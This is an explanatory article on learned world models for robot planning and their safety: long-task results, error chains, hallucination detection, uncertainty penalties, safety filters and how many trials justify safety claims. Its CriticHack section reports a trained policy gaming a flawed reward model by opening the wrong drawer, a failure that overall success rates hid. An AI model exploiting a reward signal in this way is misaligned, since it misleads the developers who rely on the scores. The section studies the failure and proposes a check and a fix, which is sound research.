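It is unclear which hierarchical method is better. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild this version of HWM because its code was not public, and their copy succeeded 14 per cent of the time at 75 steps. HWM's own paper reports 61 per cent, which would put it ahead of ID-WM. The same one-level planner also scored 0 per cent at that distance in one paper and 17 per cent in the other. Singh found that such scores depend heavily on the test. With three versions of one model, success ranged from 12 to 54 per cent depending on the distance to the goal, and from 14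 to 80 per cent when the agent was allowed a different number of steps.

*PILOT* (2026) provides some further evidence from hardware. In its system, a video model generates subgoals, a policy proposes actions, and a world model then compares their outcomes. After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, the system averaged 68.8 per cent on four tasks with a real UR5e arm, which was better than either planning directly for the final goal or using the policy alone.

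### Diamonds in Minecraft

These tasks last minutes at most. Collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes much longer. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground to find one. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 learned to do this from scratch, but it needed up to 100 million steps of play.

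In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any practice in the game. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 smaller tasks, and finally improved its policy by RL on imagined rollouts. After training, the researchers tested it in the real game, in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each.

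Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of these games, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A VLA trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Only about one in 40 of the games in which Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond, so this one difficult stage accounts for much of the failure.

During the test, a fixed list of prompts specified which item Dreamer 4 should go for next, so it did not work out the order of the stages itself. Its world model also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, so it could not have simulated the whole task from start to finish. The result is therefore evidence that a policy can learn many skills inside one model, and that those skills are reliable enough to chain through part of the task, but not that the policy can plan an hour ahead.

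The experiments support the idea that a model can gain new knowledge from less labelled data. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video included the players' actions, the model's predictions still gained at least 85 per cent of the benefit of having actions for every hour. The model also learned the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which it had only unlabelled video, with 76 to 80 per cent of the full benefit.

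A game is still weak evidence about the physical world. A mouse click in Minecraft has the same effect every time, and blocks never slip, bend or wear out. The recordings came from people using the same controls as the agent, and there were about 40 times as many hours of them as V-JEPA 2-AC had from robots. Most mistakes are also easy to recover from, since there is usually another tree to cut down. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer an arm in the model's predictions to pick up objects and turn over a bowl. But the researchers did not use the model to control a real arm.

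### Long jobs on real robots

On real robots, much of the recent progress on long tasks has come from a different kind of planner, a large language model or vision-language model that divides the task into subgoals and calls on existing skills to carry them out. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, policies that did well on single subgoals had much lower success as the tasks got longer. Adding a high-level planner roughly tripled success on tasks with several subgoals. Three systems ranked in the same order on real WidowX and Franka arms, with tasks of up to five subgoals.

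Gu and colleagues (2026) took this further in *HomeBody* with a Unitree G1 humanoid. OpenAI's Astra model directed the robot using a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and kept a record of where it had seen things. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away old cartons and fetched medicine that was out of sight when it started. It did this without a learned model of physics to predict the results of its actions. The project page shows these tasks as demonstrations and gives no success rates.

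So combining skills does not always require a world model. Language models seem to lack the ability to predict physical consequences, which a world model is supposed to supply. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra correctly identified what to do but did not adequately account for how one action limits the next. Its attempts to recover also used up steps it needed for the rest of the task. *LADDER* likewise identifies physical execution as the main bottleneck. Combining a language model with a world model might work better, though in *World-in-World* the gains from world models were much clearer for navigation than for tasks with a robot arm.

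Some policies that predict the future as well as actions already complete short sequences of tasks reliably. *RM-WAM* (2026) reports that a two-armed robot completed a three-part table-tidying job in 90 per cent of 30 attempts. That is a success rate of about 96.5 per cent per part, at which a 20-part job would succeed about half the time. A similar policy without RM-WAM's memory system succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, only three fewer.

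*北大、NTU等推出世界动作模型ω-0，重塑人形机器人的居家作业模式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a humanoid system of this kind called ω-0. ω-0 succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of attempts at 11 household tasks that combine walking and handling objects. The developers' recordings of such tasks last 30 seconds on average. According to the article, a robot that can work alone in a home for long periods is still a long way off.

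Working unattended is a much harder test than any of these. A robot that carries out 200 steps a day would fail on average twice a day if each step were 99 per cent reliable, and once every five days at 99.9 per cent. A person would have to deal with each failure the robot couldn't fix. The studies of learned world models show that planning and practice in a model can extend the tasks a robot completes in a test from one movement to several. But they count successes in separate attempts, usually after someone has put the objects back, so they don't measure how long a robot could work unattended in an ordinary home or workplace.

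## How do model errors become unsafe actions?

Most failures in these tests did little harm, because the worst result was usually a dropped object or an unfinished job. Near people or heavy equipment, the same kind of wrong prediction can injure someone. Whether it does depends on how the rest of the system uses the prediction.

### From a hidden obstacle to a collision

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that its camera cannot see. The model's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner picks that path, and the robot brakes too late.

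Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows down by 1.5 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres

If the obstacle comes into view 1 metre ahead, the robot hits it at about 0.8 metres a second. If it had been travelling at 1 metre a second, it would have stopped within 0.63 metres. The brakes work as designed in both cases, but the collision is unavoidable because the planner chose the higher speed for a path that seemed clear.

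The review, from October 2026, divides systems of this kind into six stages. For the warehouse robot, they could go wrong like this:

| Stage | What happens there | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data and observations | The system collects recordings and sensor readings | Few recordings include obstacles that pass out of sight, or a camera image arrives late |
| 2. State and memory | The model combines readings into an internal state | The obstacle vanishes from the state when the camera can't see it |
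| 3. Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts the results of possible actions | The fast path looks clear |
| 4. Evaluation and planning | The planner scores the predictions and picks a plan | The fast path gets the highest score |
| 5. Action and control | The controller turns the plan into motor commands | The brakes engage too late |
| 6. Feedback and update | The system records the outcome and may retrain on it | A near miss enters the records as a fast, successful trip |

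The sixth stage can make an error persist. If the robot narrowly misses the obstacle and the trip is recorded as a success, retraining on it makes the robot more likely to take the same corner at full speed again. Feedback can also correct the model, but only if the records include the near miss.

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. Here that is the second stage, because the camera worked but the obstacle was missing from the state. If the camera image had arrived late, the failure would belong to the first stage. If the model had predicted the collision and the planner had not used that prediction, it would belong to the fourth. Identifying the stage helps in choosing a repair, since more training data won't fix a slow brake. However, a collision alone doesn't show which stage failed first.

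Many errors never affect what the robot does. The model could misplace every box in the warehouse by a centimetre without changing the robot's route. The review calls an error *decision-critical* if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks first or whether a plan seems acceptable. Model exploitation makes such errors more likely, and the exploitability theorem shows that low prediction error does not rule them out.

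Someone who deliberately tampers with the data, the sensors or another part of the system can set off the same chain of events.

The review draws on 163 works but notes that few studies follow an error from a prediction to its consequences, so most measurements cover only one or two stages.

### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

A *hallucination* is a systematic mismatch between what a world model predicts and what would happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied hallucinations in a model with 350 million parameters. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking and arcade games, and identified three kinds of error:

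- **Perceptual.** The model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised.** The prediction hardly changes when the action does. For the warehouse robot, braking and accelerating would seem equally safe.
- **Scene-diverging.** The predicted scene stops following the real one, often through an impossible event. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

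Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signs that need neither labels nor extra training. The model predicts a compressed code, so they turned the code into an image, compressed the image again and measured how much the code had changed. They also measured how much a prediction changed as the model refined it over repeated passes, and how much it varied when the model started from different random numbers. Fast-moving scenes raise all three measures, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the task's usual amount of motion.

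On 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each sign had a correlation of about 0.8 with the real error. The table shows how well the signs separated hallucinations from sound predictions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Warning sign | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes after conversion to an image and back | 0.89 | 0.92 |
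| Prediction shifts during refinement | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Prediction varies with random numbers | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from the most similar examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Amount of data for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The signs were clearly useful for detecting ignored actions. For detecting diverging scenes, the amount of motion alone worked about as well as the signs did. These scores also use results aggregated by task, so they are better evidence of which tasks a model handles badly than of which next movements are dangerous for a robot to make.

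Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination comes mainly from gaps in data coverage, because errors were concentrated in situations that rarely appeared in the recordings. The last row suggests that the amount of data matters much less than its variety.

They also tested whether new data could repair the model, using 50 extra attempts at each of 10 unfamiliar tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, planning with the model scored 0.28 before the repair, and random actions scored 0.12. Planning scored 0.33 after the model was trained on attempts chosen because the first warning sign was high, and 0.36 after it was trained on attempts by people or expert policies.

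Attempts made with random actions lowered the score to 0.23, even though they made the model's reconstructed images far more accurate. Each score is an average of only 30 test attempts, so small differences may be due to chance. The word "preventable" in the paper's title overstates these results, which show that better data can reduce hallucinations in one fairly small model in simulation.

### CriticHack and the wrong drawer

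Training can teach a robot to do the wrong thing even when every movement has realistic consequences. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The rewards came from Robometer, a reward model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has followed its instruction.

After training, the success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead, by 10.9 points. When the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete replaced Robometer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

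CriticHack concerns the reward model, not the dynamics. Training used a conventional physics simulator, in which the drawers moved correctly and only the scores were wrong. The error begins at the fourth stage of the six-stage scheme, so a more accurate world model would not have prevented it.

The explanation lies in how Robometer scored the policy's failures. Most failed attempts achieved little and got low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Suppose training rewards high scores while penalising the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best policy then makes each kind of attempt more or less common according to its score:

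new share ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

A smaller β allows larger changes. If every attempt of one kind gets the average score for that kind, setting β to 0.5 gives:

| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share from the formula | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Opens the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Fails in another way | 68.7% | about 0.18 | 47% | 47.6% |

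The value of β is illustrative, and the real training followed this rule only approximately, but the formula explains why both kinds of drawer opening became more common. Wrong-object failures only had to score higher than the many attempts that achieved nothing, even if they scored lower than successes.

Engineers could easily miss this. They commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training, and both were true here. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures were easy to tell from successes.

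The problem carried over to a real Franka arm, where Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent before training to 24.2 per cent with Robometer, but only to 10.0 per cent with the simulator's record. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem, because it improved in both cases, from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the simulator's record.

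Luo and colleagues propose a check to do before training. Engineers run the original policy, label the outcomes and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check was correct in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one stacking task that the check flagged, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20 to 69 per cent.

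They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator resets every object the instruction doesn't name, and Robometer scores the resulting images, so opening the upper drawer no longer earns a reward. With this change, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points. This is harder to do in a learned world model, which may have no separate record of each object's position to reset.

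Systems such as World-Gymnast and RAW-Dream train policies in predicted video and use a learned model to judge whether the task succeeded. Their policies could therefore be trained on wrong predictions and wrong rewards at once.

### Discounting doubtful predictions during training

One way to stop a policy from exploiting a model's errors is to lower the reward wherever the model seems unsure. Wang and colleagues list MOPO, a method from 2020 that penalises uncertainty, as a typical defence at the third stage. The general form is:

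adjusted reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u measures uncertainty and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. A common choice for u is the disagreement among several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models should make similar predictions where the data determine what will happen, and are more likely to differ elsewhere.

Suppose four models predict the reward for two ways of driving the warehouse robot round a corner, with u as the standard deviation of their predictions:

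| Plan | Four predictions | Average r | Disagreement u | r − 0.25u | r − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 11, 11, 5, 5 | 8 | 3 | 7.25 | 5 |
| Slow down | 8, 8, 6, 6 | 7 | 1 | 6.75 | 6 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks full speed. It still does when λ is 0.25, but slows down once λ is above 0.5. Engineers have to choose λ carefully because a large penalty also steers the robot away from unfamiliar actions that would have worked well.

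WoVR, a system closely related to WoVR+, instead limits the opportunities for hallucination. According to *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), errors grow during RL in a video model because they compound from frame to frame and because the policy gradually moves away from the behaviour in the model's training data.

To slow the build-up of errors, WoVR always gives the model the first real frame of the attempt as a reference. Like WoVR+, it starts some imagined rollouts partway through a task, close to where the policy tends to fail. To deal with the changing policy, WoVR first trains the model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy. After a period of RL, it collects another 1,000 attempts from the improved policy and updates the model.

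The table compares WoVR with WMPO, which also trains policies in a video model but has none of these protections. The figures are average success rates:

| Setting | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Real Franka arm, 3 tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Real AgileX Piper arm, 3 tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Further tests on half of the LIBERO tasks measured how much two of the protections contributed. The complete system succeeded in 82.5 per cent of attempts. Its success rate fell to 79.7 per cent without the starts near likely failures, and to 77.5 per cent when all 2,500 attempts came from the original policy. That policy had succeeded in 50 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on either protection alone.

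Jiang and colleagues also saw the policy's success in the model keep rising while its success in the actual environment lagged behind, so an engineer who checked only the model would have overestimated the policy. Updating the model narrowed the gap.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep doubtful rollouts but reduce their rewards. A separate network gives each short predicted clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes:

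adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

A clip with a score of 0.8 keeps 76 per cent of its reward when α is 0.3 and 20 per cent when α is 1. HaWMPO trains with GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group, so the discount has an effect only if some rollouts in a group seem less reliable than others.

To train the detector, Chen and colleagues compared predicted clips with recordings of what happened after the same actions. They measured differences in appearance, depth and movement, along with image quality. On 50 clips that people had labelled, the detector ranked a hallucinated clip as more suspicious than an accurate one 94 per cent of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was right only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction.

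On three groups of LIBERO tasks, success rose from 48.7 per cent with imitation alone to 63.7 per cent. A version of WoVR without the model update reached 60.9 per cent. The discount didn't always help. On the Goal tasks, success was 61.6 per cent with α at 0.3 and 64.0 per cent without the detector, but a stronger discount raised it to 66.2 per cent.

On a real G1 humanoid, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. These differences could be due to chance. The discount also wouldn't solve the problem in CriticHack, since a video of the robot opening the wrong drawer can be accurate.

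WoVR and HaWMPO measure task success. Their results show that limiting hallucinations makes training in a world model more effective, but not how often the remaining failures would be dangerous.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* works while the robot is running. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that it predicts will lead to harm. One common design gives each state a safety value:

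V(state) = the smaller of the present safety margin and the best V the robot can reach next

The margin is positive while the robot is safe and negative after a failure. V is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it does everything possible to stay safe. For the warehouse robot, the margin could be the distance to the obstacle. If the robot is 1.4 metres away and moving at 1.5 metres a second, it can stop with 0.2 metres to spare, so V is 0.2. At the same speed but 1 metre away, V is −0.2 and no action can prevent a collision. The filter has to take over before V reaches zero.

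When a filter runs on a world model, it uses the model's internal representation as the state. A classifier trained on recordings of safe and failed attempts supplies the margin. The system then learns V and a fallback policy by RL on imagined rollouts. The filter can therefore guard against events that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling a drink or toppling a tower of blocks.

The model's errors also carry over to the filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training data never showed the car entering one of them, and the model wrongly predicted that a car in that area would jump out to a safe place. Training a filter on such predictions doesn't teach it to keep the car away.

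UNISafe treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next internal state, and their disagreement measures how unfamiliar a movement is. If disagreement passes a threshold, the filter counts the result as unsafe, even if the model predicts a safe outcome. The fallback policy learns to avoid these situations in advance, as it does known dangers.

UNISafe sets the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses recordings kept out of training. Engineers choose how often the filter should recognise familiar movements, for example 95 per cent of the time, and the method finds a threshold that achieves this. The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not how often a dangerous situation will go unnoticed.

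Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on three tasks using camera images, in simulation and on a real Franka arm. In one task, a person remotely controlled the arm to play Jenga, a block-stacking game. The researchers report that UNISafe steered the robots away from failures even though the training data had limited coverage.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) proposes a safety filter that relies on errors the robot can observe. At each step, the filter compares the internal state that the model predicted with the one it computes from the new camera image. It uses recent differences to set a range around the next prediction, then finds the lowest safety value within that range. If this worst case is acceptable, the filter allows the proposed action.

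The range adjusts as the robot works. In the experiments, about 20 per cent of errors were meant to fall outside it, so it initially covers errors up to the 80th percentile of past errors. The filter then moves to the 84th percentile after an error outside the range, or to the 79th after an error inside it. Repeated errors outside the range make the robot more cautious, while accurate predictions gradually relax the filter. A fixed maximum keeps the range from growing until every action seems dangerous.

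Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe in simulation and on a real arm:

| Test | UNISafe | Filter based on observed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car on a slippery patch | Collided | Steered away |
| Simulated arm, with altered timing or delayed images | Fewest failures, but often stalled | Highest success rate, with more unfinished attempts than under normal conditions |
| Real arm, with a sudden jerk | Prevented many failures | Prevented many failures |
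| Real arm, with delayed images | Prevented at most half as many failures as the other filter | Prevented many failures |

The slippery patch made the car move 1.5 times as fast as it had in the training data. UNISafe's networks kept making similar predictions, so its measure of unfamiliarity stayed below the threshold until the crash. The observed error rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the other filter took over early enough to avoid the obstacle.

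The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a similar success rate. Under the altered conditions, UNISafe repeatedly classified the scene as unfamiliar and handed control to its fallback policy until the arm stalled. Stalling is usually better than breaking the vase, but a robot that often stops is of little use, and in some places stopping is dangerous.

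The real arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed elsewhere. Cao and Bansal ran 480 trials, including trials of two other filters. They replayed recorded movements and counted how many bad throws each filter prevented and how many good ones it left alone. Because the movements followed a recording, UNISafe could not stall as it had in simulation, so the trials don't show whether it would also have been too cautious on the real robot.

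The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but this was fast enough for an arm that moves 15 times a second. Its main weakness is that it can respond to an error only after the error occurs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits how often prediction errors fall outside the range, not how often the robot causes harm. It also assumes that the robot's new movements resemble those used to set the range. The filter can break this assumption by making the robot perform recovery movements that were not in the recordings.

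### When several models make the same mistake

Uncertainty penalties and UNISafe both depend on models disagreeing when they are wrong. But models trained on the same data can make the same errors. On the slippery patch, the car's position and steering were similar to those in the training data, and only the effect of the steering had changed. None of the models had learned that this could happen, so they all confidently predicted normal driving.

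The penalty in the warehouse example could fail in the same way. If all four models omit the obstacle from their predictions and predict a reward of 11 for full speed, their disagreement is zero, so the adjusted reward remains 11 no matter how large λ is.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found another way disagreement can mislead. The study tested the type of world model used in the Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks, and measured uncertainty by how much five networks disagreed. The networks tended to disagree about a single unfamiliar step. Over a longer rollout, however, the predictions drifted back towards states that were common in training, and disagreement fell even as the predicted motion moved further from what would really happen.

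The drift can also make a plan seem better than it is. A trained agent spends much of its time in states that earn high rewards, so a rollout that drifts towards familiar states may drift towards high rewards too. Berger and colleagues found that the models could overestimate future reward for this reason. They describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative, since it comes partly from plots of individual rollouts. They also compared these models with one that predicts a simulated robot's joint positions and speeds directly. When that model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable, but its uncertainty stayed high, which was a warning that the predictions might be wrong.

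Observed errors avoid some of these problems because they come from the real world, but they would rise too late to help the warehouse robot. While the obstacle is hidden, the camera shows the clear path that the model predicted, so the observed error is small. It increases only when the obstacle appears 1 metre ahead, but the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop.

Wang and colleagues argue for several layers of protection, because no stage can detect all of its own blind spots. For this robot, one layer could be a speed limit of 1 metre a second at blind corners, which would leave it room to stop even if no model had predicted the obstacle.

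## What evidence would justify safety-critical use?

Engineers can calculate whether a robot will stop in time using only its speed, reaction time and braking strength. They have no such calculation for a learned model with hundreds of millions of parameters, so they have to rely mostly on tests. Showing that a robot almost never causes harm takes far more tests than showing that it usually works.

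### How many trials would be enough?

If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that:

failure rate < 3/n

With 25 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most robotics studies use only about 20 to 40 trials. Safety claims need many more:

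| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A robot that carries out 200 steps a day would fail once every 50 days on average, which is acceptable if it drops a spoon but not if it crushes a hand. The numbers in the table also assume that no trial fails. If one does, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

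The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Thirty thousand attempts in one kitchen provide little evidence about how the policy will behave in a kitchen with a toddler in it. If the developer retrains the policy, the old trials tested a version that is no longer in use.

### Can imagined trials replace real ones?

A world model can generate 30,000 attempts without endangering anyone, but they count as evidence only if the model predicts failures that would really happen. Every real failure is either one that the model also predicts or one that it misses, so:

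real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the model + rate of missed failures

To measure how often the model misses real failures, engineers have to run the same situations in the model and on the robot. If the two agree in all of 25 paired trials, the model could still be missing failures in up to 12 per cent of cases. A million trials in the model without a failure would lower only the estimated failure rate in the model. Ruling out a missed-failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 paired trials, which is as many robot trials as engineers would need without the model.

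Simulated trials are more useful for estimating ordinary success rates. The method that Badithela and colleagues developed, SureSim, corrects a simulator's average with a few paired trials:

estimate = average success in simulation + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

If a simulator predicts 80 per cent success over 1,000 scenes but is 10 points too optimistic in the 40 scenes that engineers also test on hardware, the corrected estimate is 70 per cent. With a physics simulator, this correction reduced the number of hardware trials needed for an equally precise estimate by 20 to 25 per cent. It gave no benefit when the simulator was too far from reality.

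Engineers can also use a simulator to find dangerous situations to test for real. Suppose a warehouse robot is at risk only when something is hidden behind a blind corner, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000. Thirty real trials of that situation without a failure would put an upper bound of 10 per cent on its failure rate there, and so 1 in 10,000 over all trips. Establishing the same bound from ordinary trips would take 30,000 trials. The shortcut works only if the robot is safe everywhere else, so the bound would be wrong if there were a hazard that nobody thought of and the simulator never generated.

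### ProWorld and the limits of ranking

Some world models now predict ordinary success rates well. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested three policies on four tasks, both on a real robot and in a learned model. Its model generates several camera views along with the robot's joint positions, because many policies need both to choose their next action. Across the 12 combinations of policy and task, success rates in the model correlated at 0.95 with those on the real robot. The correlations for two other world models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, were 0.33 and 0.67.

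The result is impressive but narrow, because the developers had fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings of the same robot doing the same tasks. The real success rates came from 200 trials, or about 17 per combination, so each rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. ProWorld's results fit the line:

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

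| Real success rate | Success rate in ProWorld, from the line |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 51.5% |
| 90% | 84.3% |
| 99% | 91.7% |
| 99.99% | 92.5% |

According to this line, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 10 per cent of the time. Some of these false successes occur when the gripper misses an object but the model predicts that the object rises. The developers reduced the problem by adding simulated failures to the training data, made by replaying successful grasps with the hand slightly out of place. Without those examples, a policy that always fails would have appeared to succeed 18.4 per cent of the time.

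The bottom of the table matters most for safety. A policy that fails once in 100 attempts is a hundred times as dangerous as one that fails once in 10,000, but their predicted success rates differ by less than 1 percentage point, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in a line fitted to 12 data points. ProWorld can help a developer choose between a policy that works half the time and one that works 80 per cent of the time, but not between two policies that almost always work.

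A model can also predict the right number of failures but get their causes wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared seven world models with two simulators and a real G1 humanoid. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth it was meant to put in a basket, while in the model it tried to grasp the basket. Both attempts failed, but an engineer who saw only the model's version would try to fix the robot's choice of target instead of its grip.

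On the two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, the models' predicted rates for each type of failure were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best predicted overall success was poor at predicting the stage at which each policy would fail.

The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving the basket, that made a policy start to fail. They chose pairs of similar scenes where the success rate in RoboTwin dropped from one to the other, then ran the same scenes in the world models. The models understated the drop in 95.2 per cent of cases. A developer relying on them would think the policy was safe in a wider range of conditions than it was.

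### When the robot and its test share a blind spot

Reusing one world model throughout a system also makes agreement between its parts weaker evidence of safety, because they can all share the same error. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy, safety filter and test environment all come from a model that does not keep track of hidden obstacles. The policy learns to take blind corners at full speed, the filter allows it, and the test shows no collisions because the simulated corners have no hidden obstacles to hit.

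Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. Suppose the policy mishandles 1 per cent of dangerous situations, the filter misses 1 per cent, and the test fails to reveal 1 per cent. A standard reliability calculation assumes that some of these errors have a shared cause and the rest are independent:

| Share of each part's errors with a common cause | Chance that all three fail together |
|---|---|
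| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap between the failures of different safety layers removes most of the benefit of having several. In their review of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data can cause layers to fail together. They also note that a policy trained on imagined rollouts can keep the model's biases after engineers remove the model from the robot.

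In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief published by Stanford University in July 2026, Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for using a world model where safety depends on it. They compare training and judging a system with the same model to "teaching to a flawed test". If the model underestimates skidding in rain, a car can learn to drive too fast and still get a good score.

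A second network trained on the same recordings could repeat the first one's errors. The test environment therefore needs different data, and preferably a different method, such as a physics simulator or real trials that the developers have not used for training. A safety filter could use a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot when anything comes too close.

The evaluators also need to be independent. Zhang, Wald and colleagues argue that outsiders should both run the evaluation and choose the test conditions. This is difficult because the most accurate simulator of a vehicle often belongs to its manufacturer, which knows the vehicle's sensors and weaknesses best. If the manufacturer chooses the test conditions, a city buying self-driving shuttles may be unable to tell whether they are safe in general or only under those conditions.

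Engineers can test whether the policy and the filter fail on the same hazards by staging hazards and counting joint failures. If the policy mishandles 100 of 1,000 staged hazards and the filter misses 100, independent errors would coincide in about 10. If they coincide in 60, the policy and filter share a weakness. The staged hazards have to be real or come from an independent simulator, because a model shared by the policy and filter could leave out the hazards that matter.

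### Accepting a simulator's verdict

Classical simulators went through a similar problem of trust. Engineers compare them with measurements, state the conditions in which they are accurate enough, and approve them for a particular use. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, adapt this practice to models that generate video. They propose five levels, each requiring the ones below it:

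| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks coherent and stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| L2 | Predictions match reality within stated conditions and a stated time limit, and the system refuses to judge cases outside them |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure comes from the simulator or the policy |
| L4 | Results in the simulator correlate with results in the real world, within the stated conditions |

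Realistic images are not evidence that a model is safe. When Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, the model that produced better images followed actions less accurately.

Nobody has yet shown that the proposed scheme's levels are sufficient or in the right order. Its highest level, L4, requires a correlation between simulated and real results, but ProWorld's results show that such a correlation can leave much unresolved. To cover rare failures, L4 would also need to limit how many the simulator misses.

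### Learned simulators in self-driving

Self-driving companies already use learned simulators for testing because the events they most need to study are too rare to wait for. According to an Automotive World report on Wayve, a British developer, the US has one crash per 535,000 miles, and 0.064 per cent of crashes involve a tree. At those rates, a car hits a tree about once every 840 million miles.

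Wayve's model *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video from several cameras at once for both common and rare driving situations. Its successor, GAIA-3, is also meant for evaluating how a car drives. Wayve said that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving in early studies, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Those results do not settle whether such models can be used in formal safety evaluation, which a project called DriveSafeSim is investigating, according to EVMagz.

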